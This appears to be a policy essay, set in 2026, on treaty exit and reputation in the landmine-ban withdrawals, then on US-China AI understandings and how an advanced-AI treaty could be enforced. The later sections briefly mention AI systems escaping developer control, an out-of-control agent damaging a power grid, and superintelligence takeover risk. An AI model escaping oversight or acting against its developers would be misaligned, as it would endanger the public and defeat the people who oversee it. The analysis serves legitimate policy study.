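In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) argues that others will judge a state that leaves a treaty differently from one that breaks it, though theories of reputation often treat the two alike. A state that leaves has to announce its decision, whereas a state that breaks a treaty often hides it. A breach may also give the other members a legal right to stop complying in response, which leaving does not. By following the exit procedure when it might have cheated, a state shows some respect for its obligations, so its reputation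 for keeping promises may suffer little.

Helfer expects more damage when the exit looks opportunistic, for example when a state benefits from other members' compliance and leaves before doing its own part. He expects less when circumstances have changed unexpectedly, especially if the change affects the departing state more than others and the state explains this.

A lawful exit can still harm a state's reputation for being willing to cooperate. Helfer thinks one exit will harm a state that seldom leaves treaties about as much as never joining would have. But a state that repeatedly leaves treaties or refuses to join them may harm its reputation as much as one that keeps breaking them. His example is the United States, which by 2005 had left or stayed out of several widely supported treaties, including the landmine ban.

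The five withdrawals mostly fit Helfer's description of the less damaging kind of withdrawal. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a large change that affected Russia's neighbours most, and Latvia and Finland had already destroyed their stockpiles. Lithuania left two humanitarian treaties within ten months, so by Helfer's reasoning it should lose the most standing. Other governments have so far shown no public sign of treating Lithuania differently from Estonia.

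The choice of lawful exit over secret cheating does not prove that these governments valued their reputations. They would have had good reason to announce the change even if they cared nothing for what other members thought, because mines deter an invasion only if the invader knows about them. The Finnish committee's report stresses that fear of mines is a central part of their deterrent effect. Finland also meant to train conscripts to use mines, which it could hardly do in secret.

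### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. It instead suspended the landmine ban under the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, which NATO members had mostly relied on to suspend the CFE Treaty. Parliament approved the suspension on 15 July 2025, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favor. On 18 July, Ukraine told the United Nations that the suspension had begun the day before. The notice, circulated as the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and gives no reasons. Ukraine did not wait the usual three months for objections.

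The reasons given in the draft law were that Ukraine had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had removed that basis.

In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reject Ukraine's case for suspending the treaty. They argue that the convention applies "under any circumstances" and that its exit clause expressly keeps members bound during a war. Ukraine may not have foreseen this war, but it knew that the ban would apply in any war it fought. They also argue that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not cover the outbreak of hostilities between states.

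Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two officers in the legal department of Ukraine's defence ministry, defend the decision in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They concede that an ordinary war would not justify suspending the convention, because its drafters had wars in mind. But they argue that the collapse of Ukraine's security guarantees and a threat to the nation's existence are more serious changes, and that no court is available to decide the matter. Ukraine chose suspension because it intends to resume compliance once the threat has passed.

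I think the critics have the better legal argument, since a ban on a weapon of war would mean little if states could suspend it in a large enough war. Ukraine's record was also weaker than that of the five countries that left. It still had 5.9 million mines in 2013, three years after its deadline for destroying them, though it cut the total to 3.4 million by 2020 while fighting Russian-backed forces.

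Ukraine also needed mines more urgently. The two officers say that Ukrainians had watched Russian minefields stop their own army's offensive and did not believe campaigners who called mines ineffective. The convention thus allowed the safer countries to withdraw lawfully but not Ukraine, which was under attack.

### How others reacted

Other members treated suspension and withdrawal differently. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that filed formal objections with the United Nations. Many members regretted the five withdrawals and asked the governments to reconsider, but did not dispute those governments' right to leave.

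Campaigners objected to both. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) shows a Cambodian landmine survivor handing over an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. The director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the decisions "political games". The mine-clearing charity MAG acknowledged "the legitimate fears of neighbouring states" and asked the departing countries to keep following the ban's standards.

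In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to recommit to ending the production and use of mines (Global Issues, *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty*, 2026). That November, the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said in a statement that any use of mines by anyone must be condemned (ICRC, 2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain this figure, because the ban bound the Baltic states until 27 December and Finland and Poland for the whole year.

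There is little sign that any government went beyond criticism. Canada, which hosted the signing of the treaty and still calls it a core priority, leads the NATO brigade in Latvia. In August 2025, two months after Latvia gave notice of its withdrawal, Canada extended its military mission there to 2029. Latvia had also won a temporary seat on the UN Security Council in June, seven weeks after its parliament voted to leave the ban, though it ran unopposed. Norway objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty but remained one of Ukraine's larger donors.

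Finland does face one practical problem, because most of its NATO allies still belong to the convention, which forbids them to help anyone use anti-personnel mines. The Finnish committee wanted the defence authorities to agree with allies as soon as possible on how allied troops could operate in Finland. This problem comes from the allies' legal obligations and would exist even if they trusted Finland completely.

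The exits also did not cause a wider collapse. The convention had 166 members in July 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine 'Suspends' Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and 162 in December 2026, according to Global Rift. Since five had left, at least one new country must have joined.

### Which countries leave treaties

The five countries' exits are unusual for security agreements. In the 2022 dissertation *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bree Bang-Jensen searched the United Nations' treaty archive and found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. Governments may fear the consequences of leaving a security treaty, or they may be more careful about which security treaties they join.

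The countries that left treaties most readily were often those most committed to international cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, even after allowing for how many treaties each had joined. If every exit badly damaged a country's standing, we would not expect such sought-after partners to leave so readily. Perhaps a good general record lets a country leave an occasional treaty without such damage, as Helfer suggests. Finland fits this description, since it had joined every treaty on conventional arms except the cluster munitions ban and the CFE Treaty.

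Bang-Jensen distinguishes principled exits, in which a state rejects what a treaty stands for, from pragmatic ones, in which it wants to avoid punishment for a violation. The landmine withdrawals fit neither category very well. The five governments left mainly because they expected to need the weapon. They said they still supported the ban's humanitarian aims, and the convention had few penalties for them to escape.

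### Reputation under an acute threat

Concern for reputation did not keep any of the five countries in the convention once they feared a Russian attack, but it seems to have influenced how they left. They explained their decisions at length and promised to protect civilians, and four of them announced their plans together, which probably reduced the blame on each. Earlier research on alliances found that states lost less trust when many others were defaulting too.

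Norway, the exception among NATO members with a land border with Russia, signalled that it would stay in the convention, according to Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*. Diplomats had adopted the convention's text in Oslo, so Norway may have had more of its reputation to lose by leaving. But its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, so it may simply have less use for mines.

How weak a reason reputation was for staying in the treaty depends on how useful the mines are. Outsiders can't easily judge that, since the Finnish parliament's committees relied partly on a classified military assessment. If mines would greatly slow an invasion, these governments might have withdrawn even if they cared strongly about their reputation. If campaigners are right that mines would achieve little, the governments withdrew for little military benefit, so they can't have expected to lose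 much standing.

It is too early to measure what the five countries have lost by withdrawing. Schmidt's study of earlier withdrawals tracked cooperation over seven years, which for the Baltic states would run to about 2031. Most of the governments whose opinion matters to the five are allies that also fear Russia, so their sympathy is weak evidence of how a rival or neutral country would react. Finland is seeking a temporary seat on the UN Security Council for 2029–2030. If another country competes for the seat, the 2028 vote will give some indication of how countries outside Europe regard Finland's withdrawal. Arms control talks would be a more direct test, because other governments could ask the five for stricter terms on withdrawal.

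## The United States and China on AI in 2026

The landmine treaty required the five countries that left it to give notice and explain why. No treaty on AI binds the United States and China. In 2026 their presidents reached a few informal understandings instead, and the two governments do not describe all of them the same way.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side at the talks in September. They were the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, as Chen (2026) reported beforehand in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

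President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington, and when it ended on 25 September each government published a list of results. The table compares the AI passages in the two lists. The White House passage is from *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese passage is from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published the same wording.

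| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

The passages are so similar that officials probably settled most of the wording together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to his term. The Chinese text does not use it, and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's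 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This does little harm for now, but if a later American government went back to the usual meaning, the American text would cover far less than the Chinese one.

Neither text defines an "incident". The term could cover any AI-assisted break-in at a bank, or only a model that escapes its developer's control. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what each government would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

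In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September texts, saying he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). By early December, no clear public account of a separate November session had appeared, and the governments may have counted their next summit as the exchange.

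### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their joint declaration with Putin on nuclear war. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also reached an understanding on military AI. His description of it varied, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

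These are different promises. If an officer orders a drone attack and the drones then choose their own targets, the officer's order satisfies the second version, but the drones arguably violate the first. Taken literally, the first version would also forbid the guns that warships have carried for decades that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". China's published record does not mention military decisions.

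Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). This sounds more like a plan to agree later than a finished agreement. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

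The promise about military decisions therefore rests on Bessent's account. He may well be right, since official records of summits leave out a lot and Xi's remark about human control fits his account. Xi and President Biden also set a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new talks. Both governments included the Lima understanding in their own accounts of the meeting, but China did not do the same with the broader promise Bessent described.

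### Could reciprocity keep the incident channel working?

If China stopped sending warnings, the United States could stop too, and China would lose early notice of dangerous failures in American models. The threat of this response gives each side some reason to report.

States have reason to give some warnings even without enforcement. If a Chinese company's AI agent went out of control and damaged an American power grid, Beijing would want to tell Washington quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Reciprocity matters more for failures that stay within one country, because a government could hide them, and reporting them might reveal what its best models can do.

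Silence on a channel for incident warnings may mean that nothing has happened or that a government is hiding something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year. A candid government would report 90% of its incidents and a secretive one 10%. If the United States starts with a 50% estimate that China is candid, a year without a warning lowers that estimate only to about 46%. A warning would raise it to 90%, and discovering an incident that China had not reported would lower it to 10%. Hiding an incident is therefore risky only if the other government has another way to learn about it.

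A government could also use the channel to lie, for example by calling a deliberate cyberattack an accident. At Anzio in the Second World War, a German commander believed an Allied message that a cloud of gas was accidental, but Washington and Beijing may be less trusting. Several years of truthful warnings about small incidents would make a message about a large one easier to believe.

The United States and China held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society reports that the arrangement did not survive the change of US administration. The new dialogue could end the same way, particularly if it depends on Bessent personally.

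Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. This was a linkage penalty, because the dispute had nothing to do with safety at sea. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the kind of moment when an incident channel would be most useful.

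### Why outsiders cannot see human involvement

Other governments could hardly check whether a person took part in a military decision. A missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a computer chose its target. Even records from inside the command centre might show only that somebody pressed a button, and an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour, with no time to examine them, barely takes part in the decisions.

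This makes reciprocity a weak reason to comply. In the missile game, a government with an effective discount factor of 0.86 complies only if it expects a response within four years. If it expects that nobody will ever find out, it cheats no matter how patient it is. The United States could respond to mere suspicion by giving its own weapons more autonomy, but then it might punish China for something China had not done.

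Reputation gives no stronger reason to comply than reciprocity does, because other governments would have to learn of the violation and also know what the violator had promised. If evidence emerged that Chinese software had started an attack, China could answer that its own record contains no such promise. An American official in the same position could cite whichever of Bessent's versions was more convenient.

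Both countries may still keep humans involved for their own reasons. Generals rarely want to lose control of their weapons, and a faulty system could start a war that neither government wanted. As long as these motives are strong enough, the promise, like Guzman's imaginary pact between Iceland and Lesotho, changes nothing. The motives could weaken if automated forces became so fast that waiting for a human decision meant losing a battle. The promise would then matter most, but neither government could be confident that the other was keeping it.

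### Chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new steps cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He argued that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using to break into computer systems. Chinese commentators answer that such curbs only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026).

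The second dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States accuses Chinese companies of copying American models this way, while Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow customers to use it to build competing models.

There is little sign so far that these disputes have hurt the talks, as one might expect if they were eroding trust in the AI understandings. Intellectual property protection was due to be near the top of the agenda at the September summit, according to Asia Times, yet the two governments still agreed on the incident channel there. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination three days after the new chip restrictions. American officials have also played down the disputes around summits. In May the US trade representative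 said chip controls had not been a major topic in Beijing, according to Fudan University. Bessent said in November that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

The understandings are weak evidence that trust has survived, because they require so little of it. An agreement to talk does not oblige either side to give anything up. In a July discussion published by Brookings (2026), a participant in a long-running academic dialogue on military AI said that the dialogue rested on mutual interest and that the two governments did not trust each other on these issues.

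The talks would also be a poor target for a linkage penalty, since Washington would lose little if China cancelled them over chips. China has better ways to retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and within two weeks China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The absence of retaliation against the AI dialogue may therefore show only that China prefers to retaliate elsewhere.

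Neither dispute is much evidence of whether the two governments keep their word, because no agreed rule clearly forbids what either has done. None of the eight items on China's September list mentions chips or distillation. One item, however, extends the results of the 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, which included a one-year American pause on the rule about subsidiaries, so China could complain that new curbs go against the spirit of that truce. A Chinese company may have broken an American company's terms of use through distillation, but the Chinese government never promised to prevent it. The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships, so nobody could call Russia a treaty violator for putting them there. Similarly, a third country that hears about distillation has no particular reason to expect Beijing to break an agreement on AI incidents.

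Conduct that breaks no rule can still make a rival more cautious. American officials who think Chinese firms copy whatever they can reach will hesitate to explain how American companies test their strongest models. Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to hold their country back may treat questions about safety as a search for weaknesses. So the disputes will probably do the most harm to the exchange of testing methods, which requires each side to reveal something valuable. A channel used only for warnings needs less trust. Caution could spread between chips and AI safety even if the two governments have a separate reputation on each issue.

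### Different views of AI rules

The two governments also differ in how many rules they want. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi has called for more coordination and proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

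Each position suits the government that holds it, since the country in the lead has more to lose from common limits and the one behind may gain from helping to write them. Both governments may also be sincere. A government that considers its rival's models dangerous has a security reason to stay ahead of them. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could come to threaten human survival, though jacquesthibs notes that it did not call for slowing down.

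Guzman's reasoning implies that a government protects its reputation most carefully in fields where it hopes to make many more agreements. China says it wants more AI agreements, so it should have a stronger reason than the Trump administration to be seen keeping the first ones. But it has promised very little in writing so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published there a shared text on military decisions, other governments would at least know what each had promised.

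## Could a treaty limiting advanced AI rely on these mechanisms?

The 2026 understandings between the United States and China require little of either country beyond talks and warnings. A treaty limiting advanced AI would require both to limit a technology that might determine which of them is more powerful. Reciprocity and reputation deter a government from cheating only if others can penalize it later. A country that gained a decisive lead in AI before anyone responded might never face a penalty.

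### When cheating might win outright

In the basic missile game, a government gets 3 per period if both sides comply, 5 if it alone cheats, and 1 in an arms race. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the other side responds to cheating after one period, complying forever is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so a government has a strong reason to comply.

Now suppose that cheating on an AI treaty has a chance *q* of producing a permanent lead worth 10 a period. The cheat still gets 5 in the first period. After that it gets 10 a period if it has won and 1 if it has not:

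- Comply throughout: 30
- Cheat now: 5 + 90*q* + 9(1 − *q*) = 14 + 81*q*

Cheating becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds about 0.20. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what such a lead would be worth, but they show that a fairly small chance of outright victory can make the deterrent fail.

Patience hardly helps to sustain compliance here. A government that cares enough about the future complies in the ordinary game, but in this one the prize also lies in the future, so a patient government values it more too. Even with a discount factor close to 1, a government does better by cheating when *q* exceeds about 0.22.

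Winning could also be dangerous, because the cheating state might lose control of what it had built. If winning carries a 20% chance of a disaster worth −20 a period, its average value falls from 10 to 4, and cheating is worthwhile only when *q* exceeds about 0.59. The table gives the threshold for other estimates of the danger.

| Chance that winning ends in disaster | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
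|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.59 |
| 25% | Never pays |

A leader who puts the danger at 10% will cheat for a 30% chance of winning, while one who puts it at 25% will not cheat even if certain to win. Well-informed people's estimates differ by more than that. A government could also lower its estimate as its safety research advanced, and its treaty partners might not find out.

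### Would a race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the dangers of a race to build superintelligence should be enough to keep states out of it. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, because some Americans want a similar programme for AI. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing a mistake.

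A nuclear-armed rival that expected an American AI system to leave it at America's mercy would have reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. An advance fast enough to overturn the military balance would also leave very little time to learn how to control the system. And if the United States did control it, the few people in charge of it could overpower the country's democratic institutions.

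They therefore think the right model is what they call a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to anything it could gain by cheating, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each side gets 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other did. They presumably meant the reverse, since they write that each side would race if the other did. With those two payoffs swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too. This is why they conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

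The 11% threshold depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If holding back alone is worth −20 instead of 0, a state should hold back only if it is at least 72% confident that its rival will too. If a mutual race is nearly as bad, at −15, the threshold falls to about 38%. Their argument is therefore strongest when leaders expect a race to ruin everybody, including the winner.

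In another example, a country races even though it fears the result. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival therefore goes ahead. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

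A promise alone would probably not be enough to sustain a treaty limiting advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic commitment between states could outweigh the fear of destruction, and they describe a public pledge as a relatively weak device. So even if they are right that a treaty needs little enforcement, states would keep it because of fear and good information, and reputation would add little.

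### The first cheat's chance of winning

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) try to work out when such a treaty would be stable. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip. This processor could prove what the chip had done or stop it from doing forbidden work.

Their model sets the value of mutual compliance at 1, and gives 0 both for losing a race and for a catastrophe. Let *v* be the value of winning, *c* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat would win the race if it did not. The treaty is stable as long as

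*v* × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that *v* is at most 1.5 and *c* at least 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first party to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. They think a chance that high would be very unlikely if chips exposed violations quickly.

Their threshold is much higher than the 0.20 in the game above, mostly because they assume a smaller prize for winning. If winning in that game is worth 1.5 times as much as mutual compliance, or 4.5 a period, the game's threshold rises from 0.20 to about 0.51. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They estimate that a state that valued land and resources in proportion to their quantity would put *v* between 2 and 10.

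With *c* still at 10%, the threshold falls to 56% if *v* is 2 and to 37% if *v* is 3. A state caught cheating almost at once still has about an even chance of winning the race that follows, so the treaty would be barely stable when *v* is 2. When *v* is 3, even instant detection would not keep the treaty stable unless leaders put the risk of catastrophe above one in three. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their results are sensitive to *v*, and that a state would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy it, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than the model implies.

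They also compare chips that only report violations with chips that prevent them. If chips only report, the victim of a breach can immediately use its own chips for the forbidden work, so the cheater gains only a small lead. The ban on using poison gas worked similarly, because armies kept their gas and could reply within days. But with chips that only report, both sides would have enormous computing power ready, and a breach could start an extremely fast race. Chips that block forbidden work make cheating harder, but a state that got around the block could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

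The leading country must also be willing to join the treaty. Aarne and Petrie think it might be, even if it had an 80% chance of winning a race. With *v* at 1.5, it would be willing only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Otherwise the country behind would have to offer it something extra.

### A draft treaty with inspectors and force

A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. MIRI thinks that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction.

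The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade inspectors.

A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then called for an inspection, the government would have to grant access within 24 hours. The Council could respond to a violation by demanding extra monitoring, requiring the violator to give up chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, and the other members would promise not to treat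 a proportionate attack as aggression.

These provisions add retaliation to reciprocity. The draft borrows its complaint procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but allows five days for an explanation instead of ten. However, the Council can approve a surprise inspection only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates by sharing everything the inspectors learn with both countries and letting each run its own intelligence effort.

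The threat of force is also less believable against the countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraqi and Iranian facilities as precedents, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China would each have good reason to doubt that the other would bomb its data centres. The main deterrent between them would still be that if one resumed training, the other would too.

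### How fast a lead could grow

Governments have often taken years to respond to violations of arms treaties. The United States took about two years to suspend the INF Treaty, even counting only from Russia's first deployment of its banned missile, and NATO members took four years to respond to Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty. Such delays would matter far more under a treaty limiting advanced AI.

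METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a year's delay means about 3.3 doublings, or roughly a tenfold rise. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows little sign of that.

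At the November rate, the time horizon on software tasks would rise almost fourfold in the seven months between Russia's ban on New START inspectors and the first American countermeasure, and a hundredfold in two years. These figures probably overstate what a cheat could achieve. A secret programme would have fewer chips and researchers than today's open industry, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into military power.

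But a state that cheated would be competing with a rival that had stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If China secretly continued at the industry's normal pace for a year while the United States stood still, it would finish about five months ahead.

In the game, a slower response encourages cheating because it raises the cheating state's chance of winning and lets it collect the payoff of 5 for longer. If the response takes four periods instead of one, the chance of winning above which cheating is worthwhile falls from 0.20 to about 0.11.

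The timetable in the MIRI draft looks fast enough by comparison. Time horizons would rise by only about 5% in the week from complaint to inspection. The greater danger is that nobody would notice the programme for months, or that the Council would argue over the evidence as NATO governments did over Russia's missile.

### Why a limit on computing power would weaken

Most proposals limit the computing power developers may use to train a model, because large groups of chips are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images can show the buildings and power lines that such a site requires.

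Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better methods of building and training models had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan is right, a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models every year, even if everybody obeyed it.

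A developer also might not need a very large site. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, 10,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and 100,000 could do it in 12 days. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts the results of different tests on one scale, finds a sixfold annual fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold.

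The table applies these rates to a treaty whose inspectors can reliably find groups of 10,000 chips. It shows how many chips could do the same work later.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,300 chips | 1,100 chips |
| 6-fold | 1,700 chips | 280 chips |
| 16-fold | 630 chips | 39 chips |
| 60-fold | 170 chips | 3 chips |

The last two rows show how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached, which matters most for a treaty signed after dangerous models exist. For a treaty meant to prevent models more capable than any so far, the lower rates are probably a better guide, but even at threefold a year, inspection soon becomes much harder.

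This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. A small team working on a new approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice. The plan also depends on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues warn that if models can do much of it, inspectors will have to monitor how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That problem has already begun, because developers have since given their models a growing share of the research.

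Chips still matter in Kaplan's account. He calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to test their ideas. Inspectors could therefore monitor a laboratory's total computing, including its experiments, as well as the size of each training run.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of models' training compute had typically been too high. A government judging its rival from satellite pictures and published models could make the same mistake and accuse the rival of a violation that had not happened. It would need inspectors or trustworthy chips to know how much computing the rival had done.

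The treaty's members would also have to lower the limit repeatedly. The MIRI draft lets a technical body do this unless the Council objects, so governments would not have to negotiate each reduction. But each reduction would make compliance more burdensome, and either the United States or China could block it.

### A treaty that depended on reputation

Finke considers a treaty whose members have no way to shut down one another's AI development. The great powers would then have little material reason to comply, and their main reason would be to avoid the damage a violation would do to their reputations. Finke adds that reputation would be especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gained from trading with states without it, though it is uncertain whether they would.

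A country with a decisive lead might need few partners, and those it did need might have no choice but to deal with it. Reputation would then fail to restrain it, as reciprocity would. If AI added to military power gradually, and others could catch up, a violator would still need partners later, and both mechanisms could work.

Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. Agreement may be difficult because, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

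An end date also weakens reciprocity. If both sides were sure that the treaty would lapse and a race would follow, each would gain 2 by cheating in the last year, since the other could no longer punish it by ending the treaty. But in the basic game, with a discount factor of 0.9, complying in the last year is better if the treaty has more than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent. A chance of decisive victory would raise that threshold.

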